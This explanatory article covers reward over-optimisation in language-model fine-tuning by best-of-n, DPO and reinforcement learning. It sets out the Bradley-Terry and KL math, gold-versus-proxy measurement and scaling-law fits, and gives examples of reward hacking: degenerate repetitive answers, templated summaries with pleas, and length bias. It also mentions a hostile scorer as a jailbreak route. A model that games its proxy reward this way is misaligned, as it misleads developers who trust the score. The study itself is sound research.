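# Reward over-optimisation when language models are fine-tuned on best-of-n samples or preference pairs

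## Background: learning from preferences with an imperfect measure of quality

Reward over-optimisation is a failure that occurs when developers fine-tune a language model to raise a score that is supposed to track the quality of its responses. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning, but the same failure occurs in two simpler methods, which fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring samples or on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other.

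### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. After pre-training the model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it to imitate example answers to the kind of prompt they care about. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted two limits of this supervised step: it treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same sort of error, and it rewards copying bad examples as well as good ones. The model this step produces is called the reference model, and the model developers train next, usually a copy of it, is called the policy.

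To go beyond imitation, developers sample two responses to a prompt, often from the reference model, and ask a person or another AI model which is better. The result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even if they can't write a good one themselves.

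### Turning comparisons into a score

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to a hidden score. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts: add ten points to every response to a prompt and all the probabilities stay the same. Comparisons therefore carry no information about absolute quality, and developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

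A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers typically start from the supervised model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A reward model's loss on a pair is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

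The estimate always contains errors, and some of them are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether their reward models scored the edited versions higher. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which human evaluators preferred the edited version. When the edit also shortened the summary, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by only about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%.

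### How far to follow the score

Training the policy for the highest possible score would be risky, because the reward model has seen only a narrow range of responses. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on the distance between them. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the policy.

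A prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, illustrates the calculation. If the reference model gives each response 50%, a policy that gives A 90% and B 10% has a divergence of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is larger when a policy favours a response that is rare under the reference model. If the reference model gave A only 1%, a policy that raised it to 50% would have a divergence of 1.61 nats. Real responses run to dozens or hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token adds to the divergence, so the total can grow large. One of the summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a divergence of 250 nats from its reference model.

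The penalty was meant to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and divided by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In a short proof in an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the objective as −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is at its maximum when π = π*.

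Return to the even split between A and B, and suppose the reward model scores A one point higher.

| β | Factor on A's odds | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

The exponential magnifies the reward model's mistakes in the same way. If half a point of A's lead is an error, that error multiplies A's odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

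Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so in practice nobody can compute it. The standard workaround is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples from the policy, scores the samples and adjusts the weights. The two methods discussed below avoid this loop.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection increases. The gold reward is the measure that an experiment treats as true quality, which may be people's verdicts, a judge model's verdicts, or the output of a larger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model to avoid the cost of human labels. Calling a measure "gold" does not guarantee that it is accurate.

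Over-optimisation is the regime in which further optimisation of the proxy leaves the gold reward flat or lowers it. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained policies with PPO against an early reward model, varying β, and had labellers compare the output with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation that strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

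Reward over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse and the literature sometimes uses the terms interchangeably. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind, so a test on held-out data exposes the problem. A reward model can pass such a test and still steer a policy towards worse outputs, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, while the trained policy's outputs differ from those in the pairs.

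*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes reward models for helpfulness that were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, meaning that a given lead in score corresponded to the right rate of human preference. Yet a reward model from the same project failed badly on a pair of answers that researchers had written by hand to a question about how US presidential elections work. It scored a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors far higher than an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. Bai and colleagues suspected that it failed because the hand-written text was unlike the model-generated responses in the training data.

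They also tried to detect the effect during training. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. This gap reflects errors peculiar to one half of the data, which is close to overfitting in the ordinary sense. It does not reflect errors common to both halves, such as those caused by the crowdworkers' frequent preference for responses with web links that did not work, so it probably understates the problem.

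Over-optimisation can occur without repeated passes over the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, often found that quality began to fall before the policy had finished its first pass through the preference pairs.

A merely inaccurate reward model is another matter again. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues showed that the expected gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of every gain in the proxy:

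gain in gold = gain in proxy × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, half of each apparent gain is real, so more optimisation still helps. Noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall, but in their experiments it did fall. Either the noise had a different distribution, or the proxy's errors were tied to the kinds of response that optimisation makes more common. We can't tell which from held-out accuracy, because it is averaged over responses the policy may no longer produce.

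### Two routes around reinforcement learning

One route is best-of-n sampling, in which developers draw n responses from the reference model, score them with a reward model and keep the top one. Doing this at query time changes no weights but multiplies the computation for every answer by n, which Rafailov and colleagues called impractical even for moderate n in their paper on preference pairs. Best-of-n distillation moves this computation into training by fine-tuning the model on the winning samples. In both versions the proxy is an explicit scorer, separate from the policy, so anyone can compare its score for any response with a gold reward.

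The other route is to train on the preference pairs directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy with a Bradley-Terry loss. This requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model's probabilities in the loss. Related methods called IPO and SLiC change the shape of the loss, and the family is known as direct alignment algorithms. The proxy is now the policy's own implicit reward, β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one it has made less probable. Because the scorer and the policy are the same network,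 updating one also changes the other. The DPO paper left open how over-optimisation would look in this setting, though Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one dialogue run and wondered whether it was an instance.

### Two usual test beds

Many of the experiments use one of two datasets. The first consists of Reddit posts with the "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) summaries that the posters wrote. From about three million posts, Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality. They released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Labellers had to judge how faithfully a summary would convey the post to someone who could not read it. In one post, a man asks for advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date and the beach but leaves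 out that it is his first date. The summary from the model trained on human feedback is longer and mentions that it is his first date, that they will cycle and that he is nervous.

The second dataset is Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the one they did not pick counts as the better one. Bai and colleagues gathered 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons with their initial model. Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons came from a system that used best-of-n, most often with n = 16, and a further 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from models trained by reinforcement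 learning.

The dialogue labels look noisier. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, while researchers and labellers in the summarisation project agreed 77% of the time. The dialogue data also came without a standard supervised model, so the DPO researchers made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

One of the test prompts asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The crowdworker preferred a response that offered to help think the essay through and asked what its main points should be. The DPO-trained model instead wrote a superficial history that described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time and continued until it hit the length limit. OpenAI's GPT-4, which served as judge, picked the history as more helpful, citing its detail.

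## How over-optimisation is measured

To measure over-optimisation, researchers train or select policies that optimise the same proxy to different degrees, then record each policy's proxy reward and gold reward. The proxy reward takes very little compute, but the gold reward is difficult to obtain, and experiments differ mainly in its source.

### Asking people

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used human judgements to measure over-optimisation in summarisation, and found that heavy optimisation made the summaries worse. Each point on their curve is one policy, trained with its own value of β and plotted by its KL divergence. They used an early reward model for the curve, trained on about three quarters as many comparisons as the final one, so the position of the peak is weak evidence about the finished system.

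They also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, selecting summaries either by their reward models or by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked with fewer samples, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by any of the reward models.

Measuring a curve of this kind with human judges is expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, a system for simulating human annotators, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's answers with a rival's on 805 prompts. These comparisons give a win rate, the share in which the judge prefers the model's answer. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance can easily reverse the order of neighbouring points on a curve. Reducing the error to half a point would take about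 10,000 comparisons, or $3,000 for each policy.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of the labellers. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a gold model and keep it fixed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train models to follow instructions.
2. Sample pairs of responses to the same prompts and mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% for testing.
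3. Train smaller reward models on these labels. These proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO.
5. Score the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and plot both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

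They shifted each model's scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. It is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. There is also a way to avoid drawing new samples for every n. Draw one large batch of N responses and sort them by proxy score, from lowest to highest. The response in position i is the winner in a random subset of size n with probability

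C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. With four responses and n = 2, the top response wins half the time, the next a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the average gold reward for that n.

Large batches still take a lot of computing time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and reported that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

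### The two curves

In these experiments the gold reward rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data separately for each method and are unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier and lower peak.

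The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the gold reward is b·d.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak (d) | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
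| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward back to zero (d) | a/b | exp(a/b) |

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak.)

If a = 1 and b = 0.2, values invented for illustration, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples the gold reward is still 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. On this curve, best-of-n wastes a lot of computation before it lowers the gold reward much.

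For reinforcement learning, if a = 0.5 and b = 0.15, the gold reward peaks at 1.55 when d = 10.3, a KL divergence of 106 nats. The peak's location and height depend exponentially on a/b, so small changes in either coefficient have a large effect. Lowering b to 0.12 moves the peak to d = 23.7 and raises the gold reward there to 2.85.

The researchers found both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but a version without this defect extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rises roughly linearly with d. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted a curve of the same family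 to DPO results.

### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the peak came later and was higher. When the policy and the amount of data were held constant, b fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every proxy size, so the whole improvement came from b. Gao and colleagues suggest that b mostly reflects the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data, which would mean that larger reward models fail less badly on such responses. The fit alone cannot confirm this interpretation.

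More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The gold reward after optimisation showed the same pattern.

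The constants followed no clean rule as the amount of data changed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses this gap by proposing a law for how gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The 2022 design is therefore still in use, but its numbers are dated because they come from GPT-3 models, with proxies that were mostly tiny by current standards.

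Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a proxy's loss on held-out pairs predicts how much optimisation it can withstand. Proxies with equal loss tended to reach similar gold rewards at n = 1,000, whatever their combination of size and data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares, in a mathematical model, a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best responses with one that reverses the ranking of the worst, and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in ranking the best responses. This is a reason for caution about held-out loss, which averages over ordinary pairs and so gives those errors little weight.

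Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but no higher gold reward. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Seemingly in contrast, Coste and colleagues found that a penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation of a single proxy, though it substantially reduced gold reward.

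A strong penalty on distance from the initial policy keeps the policy from moving past the point of peak gold reward, so no decline is observed, but it may also stop the policy before it reaches that peak. The penalty would be a real improvement only if it gave more gold reward at the same distance, and the 2022 experiment did not find that it did.

### Comparing methods that travel different distances

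KL divergence works well as a scale for comparing runs of one method, but it is misleading for comparing different methods. In the charts of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n stops at 8.4 nats, while PPO runs extend to 150. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, because every answer still comes from the reference model. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

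Much of the KL divergence from the reference model may have nothing to do with quality. For example, if a policy often writes "do not" where the reference model would write "don't", each instance adds to the divergence, but neither reward need change. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a somewhat larger rise in proxy reward to match the early gains of best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar relation with human judges. Labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally when their average proxy reward was equal, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

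This suggests that both methods exploit much the same errors in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues this using the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training can exploit this flaw by making the model wordier, and selection can exploit it by keeping the wordiest candidates. The paper adds that a proxy can be badly wrong even about responses close to the reference model's usual ones, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety.

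### What over-optimised text looks like

The most extreme examples come from reinforcement learning. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a proxy with only 70 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward collapsed after a few thousand steps while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer names no company. It starts with a passable sentence about judging firms by their donations, then degenerates into strings such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

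In the 2020 experiment, the policy at 250 nats produced stranger summaries, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post. It summarised one tenant's complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by some swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts used almost the same template, including the misspelling "postponees" and the closing plea.

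The plea matches a weakness that Stiennon and colleagues found in a separate test. They added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as the one behind the strange summaries, scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about a quarter of the time.

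Over-optimised best-of-n answers look more ordinary because the reference model wrote all of them. Gao and colleagues published the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
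| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appeared at n = 10, and further selection replaced it with fluent nonsense. Gold scores vary widely on a single question, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The last row is a problem for the whole method, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge.

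### How far to trust each gold measure

Researchers can measure over-optimisation with a larger reward model, called the gold model, which labels the proxy reward model's training data. Because the proxy learns from these labels, any gap between the two models' scores must come from what the proxy failed to learn. The gold model is also consistent, and researchers can query it millions of times.

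The gold model learned from human comparisons and has errors too. If it overrates long answers, its labels will train the proxy to do the same. A policy that exploits this flaw will raise both scores, even if a careful reader would find its answers getting worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup omits the mismatch between labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real labels. Their proxies and gold model were all built on GPT-3. Their curves are good evidence of how proxy errors grow under optimisation, but weaker evidence of where human approval would peak.

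Their labels were also unusually clean, because the response with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

**A judge model** is a general language model that reads two answers and picks one. Dubois and colleagues built a panel of 13 such judges from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, using different prompts. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. It cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, while human annotators cost $300. Ranking eleven systems by win rate gave almost the same order in the simulated and human pipelines, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

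The judges' preferences were also similar to people's. Humans chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the panel 64%. For answers that contained lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. Because people favour longer answers too, a judge that agrees with them may still be biased towards length. Training with human labels also made answers longer, from an average of 278 characters before preference training to 565 with best-of-16 and 683 after 40 steps of PPO.

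Longer answers left more room for made-up details. When asked who made Berlin, the supervised model answered that the German people did. The model trained with PPO on human labels wrote a paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck a mayor, and the answer from the model trained on simulated labels began with two tribes settling there around 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues said it was unclear whether preference training had improved factual accuracy at all.

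A judge can also hide over-optimisation entirely. One study compared the same methods using three sources of training labels and evaluation verdicts: people, a panel of judges with 25% of its training labels flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt. With people and with the noisy panel, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not decline, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

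Consistency explains at least part of the difference, but accuracy does not, since GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as the panel did. A reward model can easily imitate a consistent judge, so the proxy stays close to the gold measure for longer. When only the noise was varied, the lowest flip rate tested that produced a decline was 25%, and a rate of 17.5% did not produce one. Over-optimisation can also occur without noise, as Gao and colleagues found with perfectly consistent labels and smaller proxies. Both noisy labels and a small proxy can make the proxy a poor copy of the gold measure.

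Win rates can mislead when the same judges both label the training data and evaluate the resulting model. In the simulator, PPO on the noisy panel's labels raised the win rate against Davinci003 from 37% to 47%. When human annotators judged the outputs, the best PPO model trained this way scored 43%, no better than the 44% for the supervised model it started from. With human annotators, PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and PPO on human labels reached 55%. The single prompt's more consistent labels were therefore better for training, although the noisy panel was better at reproducing over-optimisation.

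Human judgements are the measure closest to what developers care about, but they become less reliable as the outputs improve. In the summarisation project, two labellers agreed about 71% of the time on pairs from the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters. On pairs from the model of the same size trained on human feedback, they agreed about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of six points. If the drop is real, a likely reason is that both summaries in a pair were now decent, so they differed less in quality.

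Researchers can correct for some human biases. Stiennon and colleagues estimated what labellers would prefer if the summaries were equally long. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal in the model. This reduced the preference for their models' summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time. The correction works because length is easy to measure, so it does not help when a labeller fails to notice a false statement.

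## What picking the best of n samples does to quality

Best-of-n is the easiest kind of optimisation to analyse because its effect on gold reward depends only on n and on how gold reward varies with proxy score. Simple algebra is therefore enough to distinguish proxy errors that lower quality from those that only waste effort.

### How selection reweights responses

For a given prompt, the quantile Q(y) of a response y is the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model has a proxy reward no higher than y's. A response at the 90th percentile has Q = 0.9.

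The winner of n samples has a quantile of q or less only if all n samples do. The samples are independent, so this happens with probability qⁿ. Differentiating qⁿ gives the density n·q^(n−1), and so best-of-n produces response y with probability

π_n(y|x) = n · Q(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y|x)

Picking the best of 16 samples makes the top response 16 times as likely as before, a response at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and the median response about 2,000 times less likely. All responses below the 83rd percentile become less likely.

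Best-of-n uses only the rank of the reward scores, so even if the reward model gives one response an extremely high score, best-of-n raises that response's probability by a factor of at most n. The exact solution for reinforcement learning multiplies the probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain the win rate of best-of-n over a single reference sample with a counting argument. Of n + 1 samples drawn from the reference model, n go to best-of-n and one is the comparison. Each sample is equally likely to be the best of all n + 1, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

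The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor n·Q^(n−1), which is log n + (n − 1)·log Q. Under the winner's density, the average of log Q is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Win rate over one sample | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner is in the proxy's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 47.4% |

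Going from 16 samples to 64 adds only four percentage points to the win rate, but it triples the chance of returning one of the responses the proxy scores highest.

Both formulas assume that samples never tie, but text is discrete, so the same response can come up twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that for discrete text the formulas are only upper bounds. The exact probability that best-of-n picks response y is Q(y)ⁿ − Q⁻(y)ⁿ, where Q(y) is the probability that a sample scores no higher than y and Q⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

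The simplest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because the rival sample is also the better response half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

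The KL formula's error is small for long answers. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats at n = 64. The formula is less accurate on prompts with short, predictable answers. For "What is the capital of France?" and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, it was already noticeably too high at around 20 samples. Charts that use the formula to plot best-of-n therefore, if anything, overstate its distance from the reference model.

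### A nearly optimal exchange, by the proxy's own ranking

To find a target for fine-tuning, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence.

The win rate over a reference sample equals the average quantile Q of the policy's responses. Maximising it under a KL constraint is thus the usual penalised objective with Q in place of the reward, and the solution has the same form as before:

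π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(c · Q(y)) / Z

where the allowed divergence determines c. The optimal policy weights responses by an exponential function of Q, and best-of-n weights them by a power of Q. The two turn out to be almost equally good. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best policy at the same divergence wins 67.6%. By n = 16 the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

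Other sensible selection rules can diverge further from the reference model than best-of-n for the same win rate. Suppose a developer keeps sampling until one response clears a fixed proxy score. To match the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16, the threshold must admit only the top 11.8% of responses. By the formulas Beirami and colleagues derived for this rule, it takes 8.5 samples on average instead of 16, but the divergence from the reference model is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84.

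These theorems assume that the judge uses the same ranking as the selector. Gui and colleagues' experiments do the same, using one off-the-shelf reward model both to choose the training examples and to decide which response won. If the proxy were pure noise, best-of-64 would still win 98.5% of comparisons by the proxy's ranking, but only 50% by any other judge's. If the proxy ranked responses backwards, best-of-n would be nearly optimal at selecting bad responses. Beirami and colleagues similarly note that best-of-n with a hostile scorer is an effective way to jailbreak a model. Near-optimality therefore measures only how efficiently best-of-n raises proxy reward, so we can't infer from it whether gold reward improves.

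### Errors that dilute the gain and errors that reverse it

Let g(q) be the average gold reward of responses at quantile q of the proxy reward. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is the average of g(q) over q from 0 to 1, weighted by n·q^(n−1). As n grows, the weight moves towards q = 1, so expected gold reward depends increasingly on the gold reward of the responses with the highest proxy scores.

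In the first case, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution across the reference model's responses, and the proxy equals gold reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner's proxy score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2 because the variances add, so its raw gain is 2.50. By Gao and colleagues' formula for independent noise, half of this, or 1.25, is a gain in gold reward. For every n, the gold gain is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the proxy's gain in standard deviations, so gold reward never falls as n grows.

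The second example keeps all this for 99% of samples. The other 1% are exploits, responses that always beat everything else on the proxy and have a gold reward of −5. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever its batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The expected gold reward is

0.99ⁿ · (gold gain from the first example) − 5 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| n | Gold reward, noise only | Chance of returning an exploit | Gold reward with exploits |
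|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 7% | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.32 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | −1.50 |

With exploits, gold reward peaks near n = 7, falls to zero at around n = 25 and eventually approaches −5, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

The usual test of a proxy is how often it picks the response with the higher gold reward from a random pair. The first proxy does so 75% of the time, and the proxy with exploits does so 73.5% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.5 points of accuracy just by doubling their number of comparisons, so a developer who saw the two figures would have little reason to expect the first proxy to be safe at n = 64 and the second to be ruinous.

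How much exploits lower quality depends on where the proxy ranks them. If the same bad responses sit in the middle of the proxy's ranking instead of at the top, best-of-16 returns one about once in 200,000 prompts. Gold reward can fall as n rises only if g slopes downwards somewhere, and the fall can last only if g slopes downwards among the highest scores. Noise spread evenly over all responses leaves g rising everywhere.

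In the noise-only example, the gold gain is between 0.91 and 0.93 times d, the square root of the KL divergence, for every n from 4 to 64. The gain therefore rises almost linearly with d, without the bend in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

### When a rise must end in a fall

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. This explains why the selected sample's proxy score is too high, but not why quality would fall. The winner's curse also occurs in the noise-only example, where quality doesn't fall.

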